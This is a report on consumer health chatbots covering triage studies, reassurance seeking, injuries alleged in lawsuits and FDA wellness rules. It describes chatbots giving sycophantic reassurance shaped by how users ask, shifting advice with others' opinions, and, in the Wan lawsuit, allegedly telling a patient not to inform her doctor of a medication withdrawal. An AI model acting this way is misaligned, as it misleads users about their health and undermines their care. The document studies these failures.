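A sycophantic answer can comfort or frighten, depending on how the user asks. Asking "it's just stress, isn't it?" encourages an answer that nothing is wrong. Zaboski and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. The chatbot may reply with a careful list of unlikely scenarios, which makes the fear seem reasonable. The researchers argue that such an answer confirms the prediction that therapy is meant to disprove.

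Zaboski and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with this learning. They argue from the similarity between a chatbot and a relative who always answers, but the evidence that such relatives make OCD worse is much stronger than the evidence about chatbots. Chatbots also differ from one another and change with each update. By the researchers' reasoning, a model that expresses more uncertainty should do less damage. A fair test would compare quick, certain answers with slower, more hedged ones and separately vary whether a person or a machine gave them.

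### False reassurance and false alarms

False reassurance tells someone to stay home when their risk is high enough to justify a visit to a doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a test for over-reassurance. An app could avoid this error by telling every worried user to see a doctor, but that would create false alarms, which send people for care when their risk is too low to justify it. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* argues that overcautious answers can be harmful too, and gives examples from Google's AI Overview and Perplexity that could needlessly worry a user who asked about the complications of a procedure.

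A simple calculation shows when a chatbot should suggest a doctor's visit instead of reassuring the user. Let p be the chance that the user has an illness that a visit would catch, L_miss the loss from missing it, and L_visit the loss from a needless visit, including time, money and any harm from follow-up tests.

If the user stays home, the expected loss is p × L_miss. If the user goes, the visit is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_visit. The two are equal when p × L_miss = (1 − p) × L_visit, which rearranges to:

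p = L_visit / (L_visit + L_miss)

If a missed illness is 199 times as bad as a needless visit, a visit is the better choice when the chance of illness is above 1 / (1 + 199), or 0.5%. Among 1,000 people exactly at this threshold, five are ill. Sending everyone leads to 995 needless visits, and sending nobody leads to five missed illnesses, which are as bad as 5 × 199 = 995 needless visits.

At that threshold, 199 of every 200 visits find nothing, so a normal result doesn't mean that the advice to go was wrong. A user with a 0.2% risk, which is below the threshold, can reasonably stay home, but a chatbot that tells such users "you definitely don't have it" would be wrong for one in 500.

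The threshold depends on the losses, which people will judge differently. For someone like Mallon, a needless visit may lead to scans and months of worry. If that raises the loss from the visit from 1 unit to 5, the threshold rises to about 2.5%. But anxious people also get ill, and an app that raised the threshold whenever a user seemed anxious would miss more of their illnesses. Urgency needs a separate calculation, since the risk that justifies an appointment next week may not justify going to an emergency department tonight.

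### Why asking again should not change the answer

Bayes' rule describes how new information changes a risk estimate. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds of illness by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the information is among people with the illness as among people without it.

Suppose the man with the twitching eyelid has a 0.2% chance of a serious disease, or odds of 1 to 499. An hour later he asks again but adds no facts. Anxious people are about as likely to ask again if they are healthy as if they are ill, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and his risk is still 0.2%. If he now mentions weakness in one hand, and that symptom is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, the odds become 10 to 499. His risk is then about 2%, well above the 0.5% threshold.

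Facts can also lower the estimate. If he takes a test that detects 90% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people, a negative result cuts his risk from 0.2% to about 0.02%. Time can change the estimate too, because a symptom that has lasted a month or grown worse may mean something different than it did on the first day.

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time because its output is partly random. If each new conversation had a 5% chance of producing an alarming answer, a user who asked ten times would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. A healthy person who has ten blood tests has a similar chance of getting at least one abnormal result. An anxious person may well remember the alarming answer and forget the other nine. Someone who is really ill has the opposite problem if they keep asking until an answer is comforting enough for them to stop.

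Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not help a worried user judge its advice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in their advice on psychiatric cases. The chatbots gave a high rating in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 that advised too little urgency for an emergency.

### The ChatGPT Health triage study

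Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than a case needs, and over-triage is advising more. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product for both errors. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health.

Researchers testing ChatGPT Health wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, and whether someone else had commented on the symptoms. Each of the 60 case descriptions had 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct level of urgency. Half of the cases had only one correct level,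 and ChatGPT Health was most accurate on those of intermediate urgency.

| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 52% of responses and over-triaged non-urgent cases in about 65%. The over-triage was usually mild, most often advice to book an appointment, and it sent no non-urgent case to an emergency department. The 52% comes from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triage errors. In an additional test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it did not under-triage in any of 128 responses.

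Medical data helped most with mild complaints. Over-triage of non-urgent cases fell from 95% without the data to 34% with it. For example, a man with a sore throat received correct advice every time he reported a negative strep test, but when he didn't, 13 of 16 responses told him to see a doctor. In emergencies, under-triage was slightly more common with the data, though this difference could be due to chance.

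Normal lab results also seemed to keep the chatbot from showing a crisis warning. When a patient described suicidal thoughts and a possible method, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses if the conversation included no lab results, but in none of the 16 if it included normal ones. Normal blood tests give no reason to think that such a patient is safe. This failure is especially relevant to products that add users' lab results to every conversation.

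Some patients said a friend or relative had played down their symptoms, and others said someone had raised a false alarm. These remarks affected the advice in borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable. The advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with a remark and 3.3% without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 from a model that accounts for repeated use of the same cases, while the raw percentages give a ratio of about 4.5. A friend's opinion, like a repeated question, adds almost no medical evidence and should barely change the advice.

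The study's summary emphasizes shifts toward less urgent care, but only 21 of the 40 shifts were in that direction. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range physicians considered acceptable. The result shows that ChatGPT Health was sensitive to other people's opinions, but is weaker evidence that the chatbot became dangerously reassuring.

### OpenAI's reply and later tests

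OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. It also said that it continually updates the model, and Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested a version based on GPT-5 mini between 9 and 11 January 2026. They required it to choose one of four levels from a single message, while a real user could answer follow-up questions.

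Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this format mattered by running the basic version of all 60 cases through six later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses to emergency cases. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with one letter.

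Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had been scored as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. But many said to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or the user couldn't check it. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the user had to check or report. A doctor who reviewed two of the emergency answers judged them safe and appropriate, and doubted that the asthma cases needed an emergency department.

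This criticism weakens the 52% figure as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but it does not show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between formats may partly reflect changes in the advice itself, because the models wrote a new answer for each format. Their emergency rates are also based on the same four case descriptions. An instruction to go to the hospital if a reading is high helps only a user who has a meter, checks it and follows the advice.

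Other tests have been more favorable. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one. Both chatbots rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than its older models and than physicians who answered the same conversations. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access, which made the comparison demanding, but it measured the quality of written answers, not what users did next.

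### When people use the chatbot themselves

John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health, told NBC News that a product like ChatGPT Health needs a controlled trial before launch (*ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*). An Oxford-led team had already run one with older chatbots (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). The team recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

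Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, which did well at naming conditions but less well at choosing an action.

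| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% | 49% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% | 56% |

Participants did worse than the models they consulted. Those who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

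Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations between participants and chatbots and found that the first message left out something important in 16 of them. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could usefully say. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only about a third of these were correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. When two people described symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

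The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time, and their results poorly predicted how real people would do. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated users could therefore miss the most important failures.

All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones ask more questions and make fewer mistakes. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will do better. The study's participants were also paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms. A frightened person might describe their symptoms more carefully, or might ask only the question they hope the chatbot will answer with "no".

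Another randomized trial found that the design of the tool matters. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people judged how urgent a case was before and after using either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Ada raised their accuracy from 53% to 65%, while ChatGPT left it at about 54%. The largest difference was in cases that needed only self-care. People recognized 13% of these before using Ada and 37% afterwards, but with ChatGPT the share fell from 16% to 8%.

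## What harm has been documented?

The best-documented injury from a chatbot's health advice is a poisoning that doctors described in a medical journal. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege four other serious injuries, two of them fatal. Most other known cases come from journalists who tried the products and users who described their own experiences.

### Bodily injury

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. After reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride), he had decided to remove chloride from his diet. He had consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide could replace chloride, and for three months had eaten sodium bromide he got online. Bromide builds up in the body and impairs nerve cells. He began to hallucinate and tried to escape from the hospital.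 His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the upper limit of the reference interval. He recovered over a three-week stay.

His first blood tests showed high chloride, although he had spent months avoiding it. The laboratory's method had counted bromide as chloride, so anyone who trusted the result would have looked for the wrong problem.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not tell whether it had recommended eating bromide. They suspected it had suggested the swap for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticized a newspaper headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalizing the report. OpenAI responded by pointing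 to its terms of use and saying that it trains its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Live Science reports no fix specific to bromide.

The lawsuits contain more detail about what ChatGPT wrote, but they present only the plaintiffs' side. The earliest of the four concerns Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose in 2025. He had taken kratom, which ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* describes as a supplement sold as an energy booster. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that his parents claim ChatGPT suggested the sedative Xanax when he mentioned nausea, without warning him that combining it with kratom could kill him.

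Particle.news' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen's Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health* reports that toxicology tests also found alcohol. This makes it harder to tell how much the alleged advice contributed to the teen's death. OpenAI said the conversations involved an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer public. Legal Reader reports that the parents want a court to halt ChatGPT Health until outside reviewers find it safe, although their son died before that product existed.

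Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 after surviving a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to something else for six weeks. According to Quartz (2026), he alleges it told him to rest in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. Doctors sometimes miss pulmonary embolisms, but a visit would have given one a chance to test for it. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

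In another suit, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses. He was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began using the chatbot. People often seek advice because they are already getting worse, so the timing alone can't show that the advice caused the crisis.

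The most detailed case involves Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who died in February 2026. She took lamotrigine for epilepsy and feared that her trouble with memory and speech would keep her from finding a new job. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports her family's allegation that ChatGPT planned a withdrawal from the drug over about 25 days and later sped it up. The family also alleges that when she had seizures, ChatGPT described her symptoms as part of recovery, and that at one point it advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan.

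*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) describes an exchange about an antidepressant in which Wan asked ChatGPT whether she could cut her pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT said yes and called this "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told *The New York Times* they had never heard. The *Times* reported that, according to the logs, she later asked about her concerns with withdrawal at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctors, but mostly it did not.

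Wan was reporting new seizures, which should have changed ChatGPT's answer even though her questions may look like reassurance seeking. The logs show ChatGPT's part in her case more clearly than in the bromide case, but the cause of her death is less certain. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which kills roughly one in 1,000 people with epilepsy each year and is more common when seizures are poorly controlled. Wan had been having seizures almost daily since about 2021. Stopping medication raises the risk further and may well have contributed to her death, but nobody can be sure that she would otherwise have lived.

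The advice in these five cases was about medicines, symptoms, a drug combination and a salt substitute. None of the cases seems to have started with data from a blood panel or a wearable. The known harms from interpreting that kind of personal data are milder.

### Needless alarm and testing

In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F, as he recounts in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. He "freaked out" and went for a run. His doctor said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the assessment "baseless".

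When Fowler connected his medical records, the grade rose to a D. ChatGPT still relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, which can be far too low, even though it now had his blood pressure and cholesterol. His recorded resting heart rate also shifted sharply whenever he bought a new watch, but ChatGPT treated these shifts as changes in his health. When he repeated the question, his grade varied between F and B. ChatGPT sometimes failed to use his age and sex or his recent blood tests.

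Claude gave Fowler a C, then grades between C and B− when he asked again. Claude, too, accepted the VO2 max estimate with little criticism. Anthropic replied that chatbots' answers naturally vary and that Claude can provide only general context for health data. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wide swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh data sources differently between conversations. OpenAI promised more stable answers before a wider release. Repeating the test on the version it released in July would help show whether the answers have become more stable.

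Fowler had asked for a letter grade, which has no agreed medical definition. Both chatbots could have declined to give one, just as they declined to estimate the age at which he might die.

His doctor did order another blood test, which included lipoprotein(a). MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* raises the possibility that the doctor was only trying to reassure him. But US guidelines recommend lipoprotein(a) testing for every adult, so that part of the test was reasonable regardless of the chatbot's answer. Mallon's MRI scans, which followed his repeated conversations with ChatGPT, are a clearer example of a chatbot contributing to tests that found nothing.

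A chatbot can also cause alarm by listing diseases before it asks about ordinary causes. In *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?* (Weinstock, 2026), a wellness columnist describes reading her blood results on a weekend, when her doctor was unavailable. Her ferritin was 204 µg/L, above a limit of 150, and her vitamin B12 was more than double the normal level. She asked ChatGPT why, without giving any context. It listed liver disease, blood disorders and some cancers, and she panicked.

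ChatGPT only then asked whether she took supplements. She took many, and two weeks earlier she had received a vitamin infusion that probably contained B12. ChatGPT ended by advising her to drink less, stop smoking, take fewer supplements and check with a doctor. Asking about supplements first might have spared her most of the fright.

### Errors caught in time

The US National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot called Tessa to help people avoid eating disorders. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried it and published its advice, which was to count calories, weigh herself weekly and aim for a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. Such advice is common in weight-loss programs but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell said she might not have survived if she had used Tessa while ill.

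The association took Tessa offline within about a day of her posts. Researchers had designed Tessa to give only prewritten answers, but Cass, the company that ran it, had since added a feature that could generate new ones. The association said it had not approved the change, but Cass said its contract allowed it. More than 2,500 people had used Tessa by then, and it is unclear how many of them received similar advice.

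Errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, reached people who had not chosen to use a chatbot. The summaries gave standard ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that normal ranges vary with age, sex and ethnicity, according to Android Authority. Someone with liver disease might wrongly conclude that a result was normal. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google removed the summaries for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests" after *The Guardian* reported the problem in January 2026.

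Google would not discuss individual removals. It told *The Guardian* that it makes "broad improvements" when summaries lack context, according to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*. The removals did not cover health searches in general. In IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removals but warned that AI summaries could still reduce complex tests to bold lists of numbers. No injury is known to have resulted from the summaries, but a falsely reassured reader might never connect a later illness with a search.

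In July 2026 a journalist reported in the Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)* that the chatbot had wrongly told her she was pregnant. She knew it was wrong, so she was in little danger. The same mistake could matter more to someone who was unsure, or who later asked which medicines were safe to take. Spencer Hart, an editor at the technology magazine *Stuff*, caught a different kind of error when Google's Gemini suggested that he could dissolve his tablets in water. The leaflet didn't mention this, and he swallowed them as his doctor had instructed.

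### Reported benefits

Hart also says that ChatGPT pushed him to get medical help sooner. Natallia Tarrien, who was eight months pregnant, asked ChatGPT about a tight jaw "just for fun". MedBound Times' *"Just for Fun" Question to ChatGPT Ends up Saving Pregnant Woman* reports that the answer led to an emergency hospital visit and the early birth of her baby. She says doctors told her she would not have woken up if she had gone to sleep that night, according to Upworthy's *Pregnant woman asked ChatGPT about a strange symptom*. The story comes from her own Instagram account.

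MedCity News describes a case in which access to a full medical history may have helped. Morgan Gleason, 27, has juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare autoimmune disease. A trial of a new treatment had rejected her because her records listed ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. She uploaded the records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find another trial. It suggested the same one, classifying her colitis as a milder form that did not rule her out. It also found an old note on a tonsil biopsy that recommended checking for autoimmune disease. Her family said nobody had noticed the note during the 15 months it took to diagnose her.

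Her mother, Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare, told this story at an industry event where she was promoting the agency's health technology program. MedCity News does not report whether doctors agreed about the colitis or whether the trial accepted her daughter. But a doctor can easily check a finding like the biopsy note, and a chatbot can search thousands of pages that no doctor has time to reread.

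Smaller benefits may be more common, including some that don't depend on the chatbot making a correct diagnosis. Weinstock found the chatbot's questions "extremely helpful" when she later spoke to her doctor. *I tested ChatGPT Health for a week*, a review in Tom's Guide, called better preparation for appointments the feature's biggest benefit.

### What cases can and cannot show

One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. Fowler's changing grades, for example, show that ChatGPT Health could give very different answers to the same question. Developers can use such a case to look for the cause and test a fix before they know how common the problem is.

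To show that a chatbot caused an injury, investigators must know what it said, whether the person followed the advice, and what would have happened otherwise. The bromide report documents the injury well but has no chat log. Wan's case has extensive logs, but her epilepsy could have killed her even without a change in medication. Benefits are also hard to prove, because Tarrien might have gone to the hospital anyway if her symptoms had worsened.

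Individual cases cannot show how often harm occurs. That would require knowing how many people received a given kind of advice and how many of them were harmed by it. Nobody systematically collects either figure, and makers of wellness chatbots do not have the injury-reporting duties that apply to makers of medical devices. Lawyers and journalists select dramatic cases, and people rarely publish conversations that helped them a little or only wasted their time.

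The published cases reveal little about how common serious injuries are, because any estimate depends on what share of injuries become public. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. Suppose that ChatGPT caused all five serious injuries described above. If every such injury became public, the rate would be roughly one in 60 million users. If only one in 10,000 did, there would have been 50,000 injuries, or one for every 6,000 users.

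### What data would give a rate

Surveys can measure outcomes as a share of the people who consulted AI. The Eve Appeal, a gynecological cancer charity, reported a UK survey in *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms*. It found that 9% of women who had experienced gynecological problems had consulted AI. Of the women who consulted AI, 24% felt reassured that they need not worry and 28% felt encouraged to see a doctor. Researchers would need to know how many of the reassured women were ill to calculate a rate of false reassurance.

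A study would have to be very large to show that serious injuries are rare. If researchers follow n users and find no injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate they would have a 5% chance of finding none ((1 − 3/n)^n ≈ 0.05). Apple's planned study of up to 200,000 people could rule out a rate above about one in 67,000 if it recorded injuries and found none. Among 300 million users, a rate just below that limit would mean about 4,500 people harmed.

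Researchers would also need a comparison group, because people who ask about symptoms are more likely to be ill already. They could randomly offer some people a chatbot connected to their records and leave others with their usual sources. They would then count injuries, delayed diagnoses, needless tests and illnesses found early in both groups.

Companies could measure the more common errors sooner by drawing a random sample of conversations about lab results or supplements, recording the model version, and having independent doctors judge the advice. A month later, they could ask the users what they had done in response. If users have connected their medical records and give permission, researchers could also check whether a new diagnosis, further tests or a hospital stay followed.

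## When does a wellness chatbot become a medical device?

Most wellness chatbots escape the rules for medical devices, including the duty to report injuries, either because US law does not count them as devices or because the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against them. Whether a chatbot escapes the rules depends mainly on its purpose, and much less on the quality of its advice.

### What counts as a device

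Under US law, an instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A program that averages heart rates could therefore be a fitness feature in one product and a device in another whose maker claims it can detect heart disease.

In December 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from this definition. The exclusion most relevant to wellness apps, section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers software that its maker intends "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and that is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A chatbot that suggests an evening walk for fitness meets both conditions, but one that suggests the same walk as a treatment for diabetes fails the second.

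Another exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(D), covers software that stores or displays lab results, but not software whose maker intends it to interpret them. It covers showing a user her ferritin level, but not explaining what the level means for her.

Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps health care professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, it must support the professional's judgment without replacing it, and it must let the professional check the basis for each recommendation. The exclusion relies on the reader having enough training to notice a mistake. Most patients lack that training, so advice to patients falls outside the exclusion however clearly the chatbot explains its reasoning. An answer from OpenEvidence could qualify when given to a doctor, but the same answer could not qualify when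 given to a participant in Apple's study.

The FDA (2026) confirms in its guidance on decision support that its other software policies still apply to device functions for patients and caregivers. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory compliance, calls decision support for patients "generally device territory". A chatbot that doesn't qualify for the decision support exclusion is a device only if it also meets the basic definition of one.

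### The wellness policy of January 2026

The FDA chooses not to regulate some products that may be devices. In *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, the agency says it does not intend to examine whether low-risk general wellness products are devices or, if they are, whether their makers follow the rules on premarket review, labeling, manufacturing quality and incident reporting. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA can replace it without an act of Congress. The guidance also states that coverage under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

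The FDA policy covers only low-risk products intended solely for wellness. Products that pierce the skin, are implanted, or use hazardous technology such as lasers do not count as low risk. The policy does not apply to supplements, which another part of the FDA regulates, so a company that sells both a chatbot and supplements cannot use the policy for the supplements.

Wellness claims may cover topics such as weight, fitness, sleep or stress without mentioning any disease. They may also mention a chronic disease, but only in cautious wording and only if experts widely accept that a healthy lifestyle affects it. For example, a company can say that its app encourages exercise, which "may help to reduce the risk of" high blood pressure, but not that the app treats the condition.

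The 2026 version also sets conditions for wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, blood oxygen, glucose or heart rate variability. These can count as wellness products if they:

- work from outside the body, with no technology that needs special safety controls;
- have no purpose of diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease;
- do not substitute for a device that the FDA has authorized;
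- do not prompt or guide a specific medical action; and
- show values that resemble clinical ones only if those values have been validated.

The maker's own tests can serve as validation, and the FDA does not plan to check them.

When a reading falls outside the range suitable for wellness use, an app may notify the user that seeing a health professional may be helpful. The notification may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, give a clinical threshold or recommend treatment, and the app may not send continuing alerts to manage a disease. These limits keep a wellness app from making a diagnosis, but they also make its warnings so vague that a user can't tell how soon to seek care.

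### The Whoop dispute

The rules on sensors followed a public dispute over Whoop's wristband. In 2025 Whoop released Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates a user's blood pressure each morning. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, users calibrate it once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. After that, the software relies on heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow patterns during sleep. Whoop said it had trained the model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep and checked the results against clinical readings.

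FDA officials met Whoop twice in May 2025 and told the company that its blood pressure feature was a device. Whoop disagreed and kept selling it. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, the FDA argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, even if the maker describes the feature as a wellness product. It also cited Whoop's promise of "medical-grade" insights and a gauge that marked a target range in green, yellow and orange. Whoop's disclaimers did not change the FDA's conclusion, and the agency said it had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

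The letter also rejected the claim that the feature was low-risk. Someone with high blood pressure who saw a falsely low estimate might feel reassured and delay treatment, and hypertension often has no symptoms that would alert them to the mistake.

Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that Whoop would not disable its blood pressure feature. Some specialists thought the FDA had overreached. FDA Law Blog's *Blood Pressure Rising* argued that the FDA's warning letter upended a long practice of judging products by their makers' claims. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, pointed out that by the same logic a bathroom scale would be a medical device, because weight is inherently associated with diagnosing obesity. But Karow, a consultant to device companies, faulted Whoop for selling the feature in its top subscription tier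 alongside features the FDA had cleared as medical. Apple and Aktiia had meanwhile obtained clearance for their own blood pressure or hypertension products.

The January guidance largely settled the matter in Whoop's favor. In one of its examples, a wrist-worn product that estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor qualifies as a wellness product if the values are validated and no claim implies a medical use. The agency closed the case on 17 June 2026. In Krueger (2026), *Closeout Letter*, an FDA official wrote that the agency did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", but did not say that the feature was not a device. The official added that the decision applied to no other product or later change.

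Whoop had removed its "medical-grade" wording, and a spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company had also moved the boundaries on the dial so that it would not seem to classify blood pressure clinically. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*, the company called its changes "purely visual". If so, the estimates are as likely to be falsely low as they were in 2025, and neither Whoop's changes nor the FDA's new policy reduced the risk described in the warning letter.

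### Three sample answers

The table applies the guidance to three invented chatbot answers. The FDA would judge the whole product, including its advertising and design, so a single answer can only suggest the outcome.

| Chatbot's answer | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You slept 40 minutes less a night than last month. A regular bedtime may help." | Not a device function | It concerns only sleep and healthy habits |
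| "Your blood pressure estimates were outside your usual range this week. Seeing a health professional may be helpful." | Within the wellness policy if the estimates are validated | It suggests a visit without naming a disease or calling the readings abnormal |
| "Your ferritin is abnormally low, which means you have iron deficiency. Take 65 mg of iron a day." | Outside the policy and probably a device function | It makes a diagnosis and recommends treatment |

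The third answer may be good advice for a woman with fatigue and a confirmed low ferritin. But "your heart rate variability fell last night, so take magnesium to sleep better" mentions only sleep and could pass as wellness, though the reading doesn't support it. The policy restricts which topics a product may cover but does not require evidence that the advice works. A maker can therefore comply by making its chatbot's advice vaguer without making it better supported.

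A general chatbot could give all three answers in one conversation. To stay within the policy, its maker would have to prevent the third kind of answer however the user phrased the question, which is much harder than approving a fixed set of notifications.

The guidance does not settle whether a chatbot that interprets blood tests is low-risk. It gives the example of a product that draws blood from a vein to measure lactic acid and then suggests ways to improve athletic performance. The product's claims concern wellness, but it is not low-risk, because it pierces the skin and could spread infection. That reason would not apply to a chatbot that reads a Quest lab report if the FDA looked only at the software.

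Two arguments support treating such software as a device anyway. The passage that permits wellness readings covers only noninvasive sensing, and blood results come with laboratory flags and limits that doctors use for diagnosis. The FDA could also consider a blood draw and chatbot sold as one subscription to be a single invasive product, which puts the seller in a weaker position than a chatbot maker whose users upload old results. Until the agency addresses these cases, companies that interpret blood panels cannot be sure that the policy protects them.

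### Are health chatbots already devices?

Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, argue that a product with one diagnostic function falls under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only encourage healthy habits. Their May 2026 article for the center, *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, uses ChatGPT Health as its example. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, but the FDA may look beyond a company's own statements. Martin and Peile argue that people will predictably use the chatbot to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish, and that OpenAI knows people ask about such problems. They treat the lack of barriers to this use as a deliberate part of the design. They conclude that diagnosis is one of the product's intended uses and that the FDA should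 be obliged to act.

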